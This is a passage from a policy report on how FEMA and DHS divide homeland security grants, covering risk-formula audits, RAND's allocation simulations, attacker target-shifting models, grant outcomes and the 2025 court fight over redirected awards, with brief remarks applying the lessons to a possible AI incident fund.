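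| Index | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.4% decrease | no change had this effect |
| Economic | 0.24% decrease | 10.48% decrease |
| National infrastructure | 1.58% change either way | 4.54% decrease |
| National security | 0.08% increase | 1.37% decrease |

In 2007, changing the weight given to military bases and border crossings by 0.08% could decide whether a city was allowed to apply, and nobody could have known the right weight that precisely. But it took changes of roughly 4% to 15% to alter the group of seven highest-ranked cities. The model became less sensitive in 2008, but in December GAO found that the 2009 model was more sensitive than the 2008 model.

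A city's risk score also depended on how FEMA drew its boundaries. Until 2008, DHS measured a central city, or a cluster of neighboring ones, plus a ten-mile ring around it. Congress then required it to use metropolitan statistical areas, which follow county lines. The change added almost 162,000 square miles to the areas scored and raised the relative risk scores of Albany, Syracuse, Rochester and Bridgeport, even though their residents were in no more danger than before.

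A stable ranking is useful but not necessarily accurate. An alphabetical list of cities, for example, would stay the same however the weights changed. A direct test of accuracy would compare past scores with the places where attacks later happened, but GAO did not attempt one in its audits. The Congressional Research Service noted the obstacle in 2007, which was the lack of a rich historical record of terrorist attacks.

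In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed risk analysis across DHS. According to GAO's summary, the council advised DHS to document every model fully, including the mathematics, and to validate the models or at least test their sensitivity. It also advised DHS to have outside experts review FEMA's formulas for errors in logic and for the effects of the chosen weights.

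Eight years later GAO examined the models for 2008 to 2018 and found that FEMA had not fully adopted any of these practices. FEMA had recorded where its data came from but not why it chose or changed its weights. The officials who ran the models said they tested the effect of a data element only when they added it, and they could not produce records of the tests. No outside expert had reviewed the model. FEMA said its staff had limited time and spent it on summaries for the department's leaders.

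GAO has since closed all three of its 2018 recommendations as implemented, based on evidence FEMA supplied in July 2019. FEMA had written to grant recipients explaining its changes. It had also varied the inputs for each state and city, for example by lowering a value by 10%, and ranked the inputs by their effect on the score. This analysis was an improvement, but it focused on the data, and GAO's 2008 test had shown how much the results could depend on the weights. A single expert did the outside review, reading FEMA's summaries and speaking with its officials.

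At DHS's request, Mitch, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2023) then carried out a broader review, *Independent Review of the Homeland Security Grant Program Terrorism Risk Formula and Data*. They examined every component's data and the calculations that combine them. They judged whether the formula complied with the law, seemed legitimate to recipients, measured terrorism risk validly and was simple.

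Mitch and colleagues concluded that FEMA ran the formula effectively and responded to recipients' concerns, but that building the score from indexes limited its validity. Threats had become so varied that FEMA could not reliably say which places were more likely to be attacked, and the range of possible targets could become too wide for the vulnerability component to cover. Some of the data that the law requires no longer had much to do with terrorism. The researchers questioned the use of borders and military personnel and called for more study of economic concentration before FEMA added it, but the 2023 formula includes all three.

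The reviewers also found that their criteria could conflict. For instance, simplifying the mathematics might affect how recipients saw the formula but do little for its validity. Work on the risk formula had gone on for almost two decades, but the reviewers still suggested that FEMA consider alternatives, including allocations based on experienced risk, on each place's security capabilities, or on equal distribution.

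### Cox's objections to the product formula

Better data would not answer every criticism. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, objected to the formula itself in a 2008 article, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. One of his objections is that the formula ignores correlations between the three components. Two invented cities, each with a stadium and a chemical plant, show how much this can matter:

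| Site | Chance of attack | Chance of damage | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A, stadium | 10% | 80% | $10 million | $0.8 million |
| City A, chemical plant | 1% | 10% | $1 billion | $1 million |
| City B, stadium | 1% | 10% | $10 million | $0.01 million |
| City B, chemical plant | 10% | 80% | $1 billion | $80 million |

City A can expect to lose $1.8 million a year and City B about $80 million, even though both have an average threat of 5.5%, an average vulnerability of 45% and an average consequence of $505 million. Multiplying those averages gives $12.5 million per site, or $25 million for each city. The averages don't show that attackers in City B are most likely to choose the site where they can do the most harm.

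This objection does not apply to RAND's definition when analysts use it for one target and one kind of attack, because each term is conditional on the one before it and the product therefore equals the expected loss. The problem arises when analysts use a single threat value for a whole city, as FEMA does. They can avoid it by calculating the risk of each possible attack separately and adding the results, but then they need thousands of estimates, many of them guesses.

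Cox also argued that the numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence are subjective and ambiguous. Threat is the clearest case, because it has no fixed value when attackers may shift to less protected targets. AI agents can create the same difficulty without any harmful intent, since an agent blocked on one website may try another route or another site.

His remaining objections are that risks calculated by the formula cannot simply be added together, for instance when one attack would damage several sites, and that the scores do not show where a defender should spend.

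### Whether a rough score beats none

A government that rejects risk scores still has to divide the money. The practical defense of rough scores is that they may come closer to the truth than the alternatives. RAND tested a version of this claim in 2005, three years before Cox's article.

RAND researchers compared ways of dividing terrorism risk among 47 urban areas that had received UASI money in 2004. One used population, and another used density-weighted population, which is a city's population multiplied by its number of people per square mile. A third, the "aggregated" estimate, came from a commercial model that Risk Management Solutions had developed for insurers. It covered 37 kinds of attack under three views of the terrorist threat. The researchers also gave the cities random shares for comparison.

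These methods gave very different results. New York's share was 7.6% by population, 38% by density-weighted population and 67% by the aggregated estimate. Its actual share of the 2004 grants was 7%. Across all the cities, the grants closely followed population.

Nobody knows the true risk, so RAND simulated it. It started from the commercial model's figures and made them wrong by random amounts:

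true risk = estimated risk × kᵘ

Here *u* is a random number between −1 and 1, and *k* sets how large the errors can be. With *k* at 10, each city's true risk could be anywhere from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate. With *k* at 100, an estimate of 304 deaths a year in New York means the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 30,400. RAND ran 5,000 trials at each of seven values of *k*, up to 100. Even with *k* at 10, New York's share of the total ranged from 2.8% to 96.1%.

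RAND then measured how far each method underestimated the cities' true shares. It ignored overestimates because it judged leaving a city unprepared to be the greater danger, and it squared the errors so that large ones counted more. Underestimating one city's share by 20 percentage points gives an error of 0.2², or 0.04, while underestimating two cities' shares by 10 points each gives 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02.

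The aggregated estimate had the lowest average error, as RAND expected, because it came from the same model as the simulated truth. The error for density-weighted population was closer to that of the aggregated estimate than to that of random shares at every value of *k*, while the error for plain population was closer to that of random shares. The order was the same for deaths, injuries and property damage, with or without the assumption that terrorists might use weapons of mass destruction.

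RAND repeated the exercise with density-weighted population as the starting point, to remove the aggregated estimate's advantage. Density-weighted population did best when the errors were small, and the aggregated estimate did about as well on average when they were large. Plain population again did little better than random shares. RAND recommended that DHS develop detailed models of possible attacks and, until it had those models, prefer density-weighted population to plain population.

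RAND did not test equal shares as a separate method. Random shares average out to equal ones over many trials, and because the errors are squared, an equal split would do at least as well as random shares. Allocating by population did only slightly better than random shares, which does not show that it beats an equal split, and it may have little advantage over this simplest form of fixed shares.

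A more serious limit of the simulation is that both starting points place most of the risk in large, dense cities, so a method that favors such cities was likely to do well. RAND acknowledged that a model with more detail on threats to rural areas, such as attacks on agriculture, would probably give different results. Brunet's ranking would also be a very different starting point. The simulation supports using rough scores only if the general pattern of risk is right. If it is, individual estimates can be wrong by a factor of 100 and still be more useful than a headcount.

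Squaring the errors also favored New York, where an error could be largest, and left almost nothing for many other cities. If DHS had distributed the $675 million available in 2004 in proportion to the aggregated estimate, 32 of the cities would have received less than $70,000 combined. Pittsburgh would have received $53. It actually received about $12 million. A government could accept the simulation's ranking of methods and still not want to allocate money by the aggregated estimate.

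FEMA's formula already uses density-weighted population, the simple indicator that did well. In 2008 DHS began multiplying the population of each census tract in a metropolitan area by its density and adding up the results, and in 2023 density was the largest single element of the formula's consequence score. RAND considered this kind of indicator suitable for slow decisions, such as training emergency crews. It changes too little from year to year to reflect a new kind of attack or a new defense, and RAND saw no substitute for modeling attacks to capture those.

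## Spending where it reduces risk most

Even a perfect risk score would not show where the next dollar would prevent the most harm. RAND illustrated this by comparing New York with Des Moines, Iowa. New York may face far more terrorism risk, but a dollar does more good in Des Moines if protective measures are more cost-effective there. That could happen because New York has already bought the most effective measures, or because terrorists respond to its defenses by choosing a less protected city.

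Spending where it reduces risk most requires estimating marginal risk reduction, the fall in expected harm from the next dollar spent in a given place or on a given task. RAND found in 2005 that neither the methods nor the data existed to do this for homeland security. Until they did, RAND considered dividing money in proportion to risk the "next best approach", because a place with more risk probably has more and larger opportunities to reduce it. A simple model shows when this reasoning holds.

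### The return on the last dollar

Suppose a region expects to lose R a year if it spends nothing on protection, and that spending x leaves it with:

remaining risk = R × e^(−kx)

The constant k measures how quickly spending reduces risk. If x is in millions of dollars and k is 0.1, each extra $1 million removes about a tenth of the remaining risk, so the first million removes the most. The marginal risk reduction at any level of spending is k times the remaining risk.

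Total risk is lowest when the last dollar buys the same reduction in every region that receives money. If the last dollar reduced risk more in one region than in another, moving a dollar to the first region would lower total risk. A region should get nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere. Cromwell and Drozd (2008), in *A Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States*, derive the same rule for homeland security grants and conclude that it would concentrate spending in a few populous states with many likely targets.

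Take two regions with expected losses of $100 million and $10 million a year, a k of 0.1 in both, and a budget of $30 million. At first a dollar removes ten times as much risk in the larger region, so all the early money should go there. After about $23 million, that region's remaining risk has fallen to $10 million, the same as the other's, and the two should share the rest equally:

x₁ − x₂ = ln(100 ÷ 10) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 23.0

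x₁ + x₂ = 30

The best split is about $26.5 million and $3.5 million, which leaves a total risk of $14.1 million. RAND's substitute, dividing the money in proportion to risk, gives the regions $27.3 million and $2.7 million and leaves almost the same risk, $14.15 million. An equal split leaves $24.5 million.

The proportional rule does this well partly because of the size of the budget, as the next table shows.

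| Budget | Best split | Risk left by best split | Risk left by proportional split | Risk left by equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million and $0 | $46.8 million | $49.4 million | $66.7 million |
| $30 million | $26.5 million and $3.5 million | $14.1 million | $14.15 million | $24.5 million |
| $100 million | $61.5 million and $38.5 million | $0.4 million | $4.0 million | $0.7 million |

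At a budget of $100 million, the proportional rule gives the larger region far more money than it takes to remove most of the risk there, so an equal split does much better. The equal split starts to do better at about $56 million, so a fund should concentrate its money when its budget is small and can spread it more evenly when the budget is larger.

The budget in this calculation includes all spending on protection, whoever pays for it, not only the grant. If New York City has already spent heavily from its own taxes, a federal dollar there reduces risk by less than it would have without that spending. FEMA's risk score reflects this only to the extent that its measure of vulnerability falls as a city's defenses improve, and much of that measure consists of factors such as borders and visitor numbers, which no grant will change.

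The rule also leaves open who should pay. Cromwell and Drozd propose adjusting federal payments according to how much of its own protection each state can afford. A rich state with many targets might then get less federal help with the cost, even if it needs a great deal of protection.

### Places where money achieves little

RAND's reasoning assumes that a riskier place offers better opportunities to reduce risk. Suppose instead that money works less well in the high-risk region, perhaps because its hospitals depend on AI systems that only a distant company can repair. The budget is again $30 million, and k stays at 0.1 in the low-risk region.

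| k in the high-risk region | Best split (high-risk region first) | Risk left by best split | Risk left by proportional split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $26.5 million and $3.5 million | $14.1 million | $14.15 million |
| 0.02 | $30 million and $0 | $64.9 million | $65.6 million |
| 0.01 | $27.3 million and $2.7 million | $83.7 million | $83.7 million |
| 0.001 | $6.9 million and $23.1 million | $100.3 million | $104.9 million |

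When k falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the high-risk region should get more money because its good opportunities to reduce risk run out more slowly. The last dollar spent there still removes more risk than the first dollar would in the other region. Cromwell and Drozd found a similar effect when they compared chemical plants with the Golden Gate Bridge. If both faced the same chance of a successful attack and the same losses, the plants would get $1.10 for every $1.00 spent on the bridge under their model, because the plants were harder to protect.

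The best split reverses only when money achieves almost nothing in the high-risk region. At a k of 0.001, the best split removes $9.7 million of risk, an equal split $9.3 million, and the proportional split only $5.1 million. The proportional rule therefore holds up fairly well under ordinary differences in how effectively money reduces risk, but it can waste most of a fund on a danger that local spending cannot reduce. Officials can avoid that mistake without a precise estimate of k if they know whether the recipient controls whatever might fail.

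### The minimum cost of a working team

The smooth curve also implies that every dollar buys some protection, which is untrue of anything that needs a full team. Staffing a monitoring desk around the clock takes at least five analysts, since a week has 168 hours and each analyst works about 40. If an analyst costs $150,000 a year, the desk costs $750,000. A $300,000 grant would pay for two analysts and leave the desk unstaffed for more than half the week.

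Suppose that in the two-region example, with k at 0.1 in both, spending less than $5 million in a region does nothing to reduce its risk, while spending $5 million or more works as before. The $3.5 million that was best for the smaller region would now have no effect, and neither would its proportional share of $2.7 million. The government should give the smaller region exactly $5 million, which leaves a total risk of $14.3 million. If the minimum rises above about $7 million, the smaller region should get nothing, because funding a team there would take too much money from the larger region.

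Some states have divided their federal money into amounts far below any such minimum. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) cites a report that California gave each county a base amount of $5,000. It also quotes an official from a rural county in Washington state that was receiving equipment it would not use: "This equipment could have gone to Seattle where the real threat is."

Minimum costs are therefore a reason to make fewer, larger awards or to fund teams that several regions share. They can also justify a guaranteed minimum award, but only if it covers the cost of the team and isn't split up. The $872,550 of its SHSP award that Kansas may keep at the state level is just enough to pay for the monitoring desk. The rest of the award could easily be split into amounts too small to pay for one.

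### Attackers who move to softer targets

So far the examples have treated risk as a matter of chance, as it is with storms. Target shifting changes the calculation.

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compared spending against chance events with spending against an adversary, assuming that each dollar spent at a site reduces risk by as much as the one before. The best policy against chance is to concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites, and neither matches a proportional split.

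The best way to divide a security budget depends on whether attackers choose their targets based on the defenses. In a hypothetical example, a government has $30 million to protect two ports. An attack would cause $100 million in damage at the first port and $90 million at the second. Each $1 million spent on security reduces that loss by $2 million at the first port but by only $1 million at the second. If an attack is equally likely at either port regardless of spending, all the money should go to the first, where it cuts the loss to $40 million. But an attacker who can see the defenses will then choose the second port and cause $90 million in damage. Spending $13.3 million on the first port and $16.7 million on the second reduces the possible loss to about $73.3 million at both, so the attacker gains nothing by switching.

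An uneven split can also be the best defense against an adaptive attacker. If the two regions in the earlier example stood to lose $100 million and $10 million from an attack, and k were 0.1 in both, the best split would again be $26.5 million and $3.5 million. That would leave a possible loss of about $7 million in each region, which satisfies both the rule for chance and the rule for an adversary. The two rules give different answers when money reduces losses more effectively in one region than in the other.

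Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, applied this kind of model to the 47 cities in RAND's study and the $675 million in UASI grants for 2004. They used the property losses that RAND had reported for each city as the value of attacking it, and the exponential curve for the chance that an attack succeeds. How many cities the government should fund against a fully adaptive attacker depended on how well money worked:

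| k per $1 million | Cut in the chance of success from the first $1 million | Cities funded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 6 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 25 |
| 1 | 63% | 47 |

One of the paper's examples uses the lowest value of k and an attacker with an 80% chance of being adaptive. New York gets almost $300 million, Chicago about $171 million and Philadelphia about $500,000. Each of the six funded cities still faces a possible loss of about $21 million. Boston gets nothing, because an attack there would cause a loss of only $18 million even without defenses. In reality, DHS gave New York $47 million and Boston $19 million that year.

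Spreading money therefore makes the most sense when many targets are about equally valuable and the budget is large enough, or the defenses effective enough, to protect them. This is a much better reason to move money from New York to Chicago or San Francisco than to give every state a share.

Bier, summarizing work with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, adds that governments do not know what attackers want. In their model, the attacker sees the defenses and picks the site with the highest expected payoff, while the defender can only guess how much the attacker values each site. This uncertainty is a reason to protect several valuable sites. But when the budget is tight and the sites differ widely in value, it is often best to leave the less valuable ones undefended. Defending them takes money from the more valuable sites and makes those sites relatively more attractive to attack. Bier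 concludes that it may well be right not to spend much more on protecting smaller states.

A small target is also less likely to be attacked when there are many others like it. Bier compares one large water system in a capital city with the many small systems that serve towns. Even an attacker equally willing to strike a small system is unlikely to choose any particular one, so protecting them all would cost a great deal and prevent little. If thousands of targets are equally likely to be attacked, the best policy in the model is to defend none of them.

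The government's assumptions about attackers' aims can change which cities it funds. In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) started with two hypothetical experts' rankings of ten cities by their appeal to terrorists and inferred what attackers would have to value to produce each ranking. One expert ranked Houston fourth, but a model based only on population and property losses gave it modest funding. When the researchers added air departures and bridge traffic, the model matched that expert's ranking much better. Real intelligence analysts could supply such rankings without quantifying any risk.

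These models rest on strong assumptions about attackers. In Bier's model, attackers observe every defense and attack only one site, and their preferences do not depend on how well a site is protected. As Bier notes, the last assumption excludes hackers who attack the most secure systems for the challenge. Shan and Zhuang tested what happens when the government wrongly believes that an attacker adapts. With the $675 million budget, planning for an adaptive attacker was the safer choice in all their examples unless the chance of facing a non-adaptive one was at least 73%. That result is useful for an AI fund because the fund would have to prepare for accidents as well as for criminals.

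Attackers who switch targets also create a problem for programs that let local governments choose their own projects. Each town has a reason to buy protection that only diverts attackers to its neighbors, which then have to respond. Everyone ends up spending too much, in what Bier calls a "security race". Computer security can produce the opposite problem, because a town that stops a virus also protects the towns it would have spread to. Towns can then rely on one another's efforts and all spend too little. An AI incident fund could face both problems, since blocked agents may move to other sites and one weak connection can expose a whole shared network.

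Some spending protects every site at once. One model in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) lets the defender guard individual sites and also pay for border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which an attacker cannot avoid by choosing a softer target. For AI incidents, the closest equivalent is a central monitoring team, which no formula for dividing money among regions would fund.

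### What the grants have achieved

Each of these calculations needs an estimate of how much protection a dollar buys. The United States has distributed preparedness grants for more than two decades without producing such an estimate. In March 2008, after DHS had distributed more than $19 billion, GAO told Congress, "We still know little about how states have used federal funds." DHS monitored what recipients spent, but this did not show whether the money had reduced risk or even added to total spending, since a state could use a grant to replace its own money and gain no extra protection.

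GAO returned to the question in 2012 and audited SHSP, UASI and two similar grant programs for ports and transit systems. Together, the four programs had distributed $20.3 billion over ten years. FEMA had introduced performance measures for SHSP and UASI in 2011, but GAO found that they did not assess whether the programs worked. FEMA was still developing measures that would do so.

The same audit found that the four programs had similar goals and paid for similar projects in the same regions. Two FEMA divisions reviewed the applications and had no process for sharing information. GAO then examined all 1,957 projects that five urban areas had submitted over three years and found no duplication. Overlap can be justified, since a port and a city may each need radios, but it makes marginal risk reduction harder to estimate. If a port grant has already paid for a patrol boat, a second boat paid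 for by UASI reduces risk much less than the first.

Most descriptions of the grants' achievements list purchases. Thompson Grants' *Sneak Preview* (2018) reports that New York used UASI money to develop its Domain Awareness System, which combines surveillance and physical barriers to protect places such as Times Square. Newark and Jersey City bought cameras, lighting, fences and bollards for their business districts. These purchases are easy to count, but their value depends on how many attacks they prevent and how many they divert to other places.

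#### States' assessments of themselves

States and territories assess their own capabilities, and these assessments are the closest thing to a national measure of results. From 2013 to 2018, jurisdictions put $7.3 billion of the $8.3 billion in FEMA preparedness grants toward preventing terrorism, responding to emergencies, and general functions such as planning. According to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020), they also reported being better prepared in these areas than in others. They consistently rated some capabilities in the remaining areas lowest, including disaster housing and cybersecurity.

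GAO concluded that the grants had helped build some capabilities. The pattern fits that conclusion, but it would also appear if states had spent the money on things they already did well. If the ratings are right, the persistent gaps suggest that some of the money could have done more good if spent on neglected capabilities, where the first dollars may achieve the most. FEMA encouraged jurisdictions to close these gaps but did not require it.

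States also measure themselves against targets they choose. In December 2025, GAO reported that ten states hit by recent disasters said they could meet between 12% and 90% of their emergency response targets. The range may reflect real differences in capability, but a state can also score well by setting low targets. A state that plans to shelter 1,000 people and can do so meets its target, while one that plans for 50,000 and can shelter 40,000 does not. States have little financial reason to distort their results, which do not affect the size of their grants, but the results are still not comparable because the targets differ.

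FEMA has had other ways to learn what works. Its standard practice is to review what went well and badly after a major disaster, but GAO found that it had completed reviews for only 29% of the disasters from 2017 to 2019. In 2011 GAO recommended a national assessment of capability gaps, with measurable objectives, to guide the grants, but FEMA had not finished that work by March 2020. FEMA has since made progress, including a first review of the federal government's own capabilities in 2022, and GAO has closed a related 2020 recommendation as implemented. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the difficulty of evaluating the grants' real-world impact without clear metrics or transparent reporting as a recurring issue for Congress.

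Six states told GAO that FEMA grants funded between 42% and 74% of their emergency management workforce. In the earlier comparison by Maguire and Reese, the grants' share of all public safety spending averaged only 1.39%. Cutting the grants could therefore shrink a state's emergency office considerably, even if it had little effect on police and fire departments.

*Emergency Management Performance Grants* (2026) addresses the separate question of how much safety those employees provide. It is an annual report by the emergency managers' associations, IAEM-USA and NEMA, on the return from a grant that goes to every state. About half of the grant pays for emergency management staff, so the associations have a stake in the answer.

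#### How many attacks the money would have to prevent

Even when a program's effect has not been measured, we can calculate how large it would have to be to justify the cost. John Mueller and Mark Stewart do this in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* for homeland security spending of $75 billion a year. They divide the cost by the losses from one attack, which gives the number of attacks the spending must prevent to pay for itself. The last column of the table applies the same arithmetic to the $978.5 million budgeted for SHSP and UASI in 2026.

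| Attack of the same size as | Loss | To justify $75 billion a year | To justify SHSP and UASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston bombing | $500 million | 150 a year | about 2 a year |
| London bombing | $5 billion | 15 a year | 1 every 5 years |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 1 every 2.7 years | 1 every 204 years |

The $75 billion looks hard to justify unless one believes that very large attacks would otherwise be common. The grants are much easier to justify, and someone who thinks they help even slightly to prevent another September 11 could reasonably support them. But the answer depends heavily on the worst case considered. Mueller and Stewart estimate that a nuclear bomb at New York's Grand Central Station would cause a $5 trillion loss, so preventing one such attack every 67 years would justify the full $75 billion.

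The test also applies only to a budget as a whole. A program could pass easily even if its last $100 million achieved nothing, or fail even if its first $100 million was well spent. So the test can help a legislature decide whether a fund is plausible, but not how to divide the money.

### Stronger evidence from natural disasters

Floods and storms happen often enough for researchers to compare spending with the damage that follows. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated that $1 of US federal spending on disaster preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. They also found that voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, which helps explain why a government might neglect preparedness despite its high return.

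The $15 figure is much less certain than it sounds. The government did not assign preparedness money at random, and places that sought it may also have had stricter building codes or more capable officials, which could also have reduced damage. A few enormous disasters account for much of the damage in such data, so an estimate can change a lot depending on which years it covers. The figure is also an average for natural disasters, and it doesn't imply that a grant for counterterrorism or AI incidents would earn a similar return.

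Mitigation means reducing the damage a disaster can do, for example by raising a house above flood level. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) that federal mitigation grants save $6 for every $1 spent. The savings were about $7 for river floods and $3 for earthquakes.

These savings estimates come largely from models of future disasters rather than from observed losses. FEMA also generally requires a mitigation project's expected benefits to exceed its costs, so the average leaves out weaker proposals and may overstate what an additional dollar would achieve. But even rough figures like these let officials compare the return on flood projects with the return on earthquake projects, which nobody can yet do for security bollards and intelligence analysts. Disaster mitigation has another advantage over protection against terrorists,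 who can respond by switching to a less protected target.

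## How scores become awards and where politics enters

FEMA's risk scores don't include dollar amounts, so officials must convert them into awards. For UASI, they rank the cities, exclude those below a cut-off and sort the rest into funding bands. They then offer the Secretary of Homeland Security several ways to divide the money. The later steps leave a good deal to judgment, unlike the first ones, which mostly follow from the scores.

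### From ranking to award

FEMA scores the 100 most populous metropolitan areas for risk. Since 2015, Congress has told it to fund only areas that together account for up to 85% of national risk, according to GAO's 2018 audit. In 2018, 32 areas qualified. If they accounted for the full 85%, the other 68 averaged about 0.2% of the risk each, so the cut-off concentrated the money without leaving out any area with a large risk score.

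A city can fall below the cut-off without becoming any safer. In an invented example, eight cities score 100, 40, 20, 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. The total is 200, and the first four cities hold 170, exactly the 85% limit. If risk in the top-scoring city rises by a fifth, to 120, the total becomes 220 and the limit 187. The first three cities now hold 180, and adding the fourth would bring the sum to 190, so that city loses its grant although nothing there has changed. FEMA would rescale the scores to put the top city back at 100, but that would not change any city's share of the total.

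San Antonio, Texas, and Hampton Roads, a group of port cities in Virginia, were near the funding cutoff for years. By GAO's count, between 2008 and 2018 both received UASI money only in 2008, 2009, 2014, 2017 and 2018. Their funding probably depended on more than changes in their own risk. Congress limited the program to 25 areas in 2013, and both areas returned the next year, when FEMA funded 39.

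UASI projects run for two to three years, which makes such gaps less damaging. The 2014 awards could have kept a project going until the money returned in 2017. But the 2009 awards would have run out by about 2012, leaving both cities without UASI money for the next two years. A city can still use such intermittent funding to buy equipment, such as a bomb-disposal robot, but it would struggle to pay for continuing staff, such as an intelligence analyst.

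FEMA introduced funding bands in 2013 to make awards steadier. Cities with similar scores go into the same band and receive the same amount. In 2018, San Antonio, Hampton Roads and Orlando each got $1.5 million, while Sacramento, Pittsburgh and Portland each got $2.5 million. Officials told GAO that one city could rise four ranks and another fall six without either changing bands, as long as their scores stayed close. This is sensible for the lower part of the ranking, where scores differ so little that the order means almost nothing. But awards jump at the edge of each band. In 2018, a city that moved from the $1.5 million band to the $2.5 million band would have gained two-thirds more money for what might have been a tiny change in its score.

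FEMA draws the bands by looking for natural gaps between scores and considering what cities received in earlier years. It then gives the Secretary a set of funding options, which can vary with the leadership's priorities and concerns. Every option covers only cities above the cut-off, so the Secretary chooses how much each eligible city gets. FEMA officials said the department's leaders also consider "any special circumstances", which could cover almost anything. SHSP leaves similar discretion over money above the legal minimum, because both policy decisions and the risk model affect how FEMA divides it.

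### New York's reduced award in 2006

In 2006 New York City's UASI award fell by about 40%. The whole program shrank by 14%, to about $711 million, so the smaller budget explains only part of the city's loss. That year's awards raised concerns in Congress, which asked GAO to examine how DHS had made them.

According to GAO's *Homeland Security Grants* (2007), DHS had adopted the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, and had for the first time scored how effective each city's spending plans were likely to be. Each city proposed up to 15 investments, and 17 panels of police officers, firefighters and other professionals scored them on criteria such as impact and sustainability. DHS combined the risk and effectiveness scores to sort 46 cities into four categories and decided how much money each category would get. It then calculated each city's award with a formula that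 weighted risk at two-thirds and effectiveness at one-third.

An effectiveness score can greatly reduce the influence of risk. Suppose that one city scores 90 for risk and 45 for its plans, while another in the same category scores 45 and 90:

first city: (2 × 90 + 45) ÷ 3 = 75

second city: (2 × 45 + 90) ÷ 3 = 60

If awards follow the combined scores, the first city gets only 25% more money despite facing twice the risk.

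The idea behind the change was sound, but the panels judged written proposals, so a city with skilled grant writers could score well even if it was no better able to reduce risk than its neighbors.

GAO found that about 70% of the UASI money went to the two categories with the higher-risk candidates, but that the scores did not automatically determine the awards. DHS officials decided which categories to favor, and the Secretary made the final choice from several options. New York therefore could not have worked out from the formula alone why it had lost so much, although nothing in GAO's account suggests that DHS was punishing it.

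### Whether party politics explains the awards

Soon after 2001, critics began claiming that politics determined who received homeland security money. Gilliard-Matthews and Schneider tested this claim in *Politics or Risks* (2011), using data on seven grant subprograms for 2003 to 2006. They ran a separate linear regression for each year to estimate how a state's total grant per resident varied with measures of risk and of partisan politics.

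Party politics had no detectable relationship with the grants in any of the four years. States with more risk received less per resident, even after the allocation rules changed in 2006 to tie the money more closely to risk.

Much of that negative relationship probably comes from the guaranteed minimum. Under the SHSP formula used until 2005, a state with 0.2% of the national population received about six and a half times as much per resident as a state with 12%. Any measure of risk that rises with population will therefore be associated with smaller grants per resident, even in a year with no political decisions. An analysis of total dollars could give a different result, because New York and California received the largest sums.

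The finding on partisanship also has limits. Each regression included only about 50 states, so a modest partisan effect could easily go undetected. A formula fixed most of the money, which left officials little opportunity to favor their allies. Politics can also influence how a formula is written. Senators of both parties from small states had a reason to support a high minimum, and a test for partisan effects would not detect that kind of influence.

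State totals also would not show whether an administration moved UASI money from one city to another within the same state. The study is decent evidence against large partisan distortions in the program's early years, but not under later administrations with more discretion or stronger motives.

### The 2025 reallocation

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered DHS to keep federal money from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, states and cities that limit how much their police help enforce federal immigration law. In March, DHS made such help a condition of its grants. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued, and Judge William Smith of the federal district court in Rhode Island struck down the condition on September 24. A DHS spokesperson responded that no lawsuit would stop the department.

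FEMA had meanwhile been running that year's grants in the normal way. In its notice of August 1, it gave an expected amount for every state and eligible city and promised to divide SHSP money according to its risk method and the legal minimums. Later that month it issued profiles showing each recipient's relative risk. On September 12 it said that the law required it to allocate the grants by relative risk alone, without regard to policy considerations, and described the published amounts as final.

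Fifteen days later, and four days before the funds were due to expire, FEMA issued very different awards. Eleven states and the District of Columbia went to court on September 29. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) compared the SHSP and UASI amounts in the notice with the awards, and listed some of the states that had gained:

| Recipient | August notice | September award | Change |
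|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $130.4 million | $27.7 million | −79% |
| District of Columbia | $29.6 million | $8.8 million | −70% |
| Illinois | $43.9 million | $13.8 million | −69% |
| New Jersey | $19.0 million | $9.8 million | −49% |
| Minnesota | $13.9 million | $7.3 million | −47% |
| California | $165.2 million | $110.6 million | −33% |
| Massachusetts | $22.2 million | $15.3 million | −31% |
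| Washington | $18.2 million | $16.1 million | −11% |
| Texas | $113 million | $138 million | +22% |
| Missouri | $15 million | $25 million | +68% |
| North Carolina | $9 million | $21 million | +136% |

The cuts in the table total about $233 million, and New York accounts for $103 million of that. The total rose to $242 million when Pennsylvania's governor joined the suit. The only explanation in the award letters was the phrase "Adjusted per DHS directive", which appears 26 times in the letter to Illinois. In the previous eight years, Illinois's final SHSP and UASI awards had matched the notice to the dollar.

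FEMA did not revise its risk rankings between the notice and the awards. It had recently moved Philadelphia up four places, to seventh in the country, yet the city's award fell from more than $18 million to nothing. Wyoming received $6,000,628 from SHSP, more than New York State's $5,624,924. Outside the places that sued, only Georgia and Louisiana lost money, and the cuts fell on Atlanta and New Orleans, which DHS also regarded as sanctuary cities.

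In a related case, DHS took $34 million in transit security money from New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority and admitted in a sworn declaration that it did so because the authority was based in a sanctuary city. A federal court in New York ruled the cut unlawful on October 16.

### How the court tested the awards

The states' case went to Judge Mary McElroy, whom Trump had appointed to the same Rhode Island court. According to Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Noem*, a history of the litigation, she froze the grants on September 30 and later narrowed the freeze to the $245.5 million that DHS had moved. The freeze mattered because the money was about to lapse, and the states might never have recovered it from other recipients. McElroy refused to let Texas join the case to defend its larger award.

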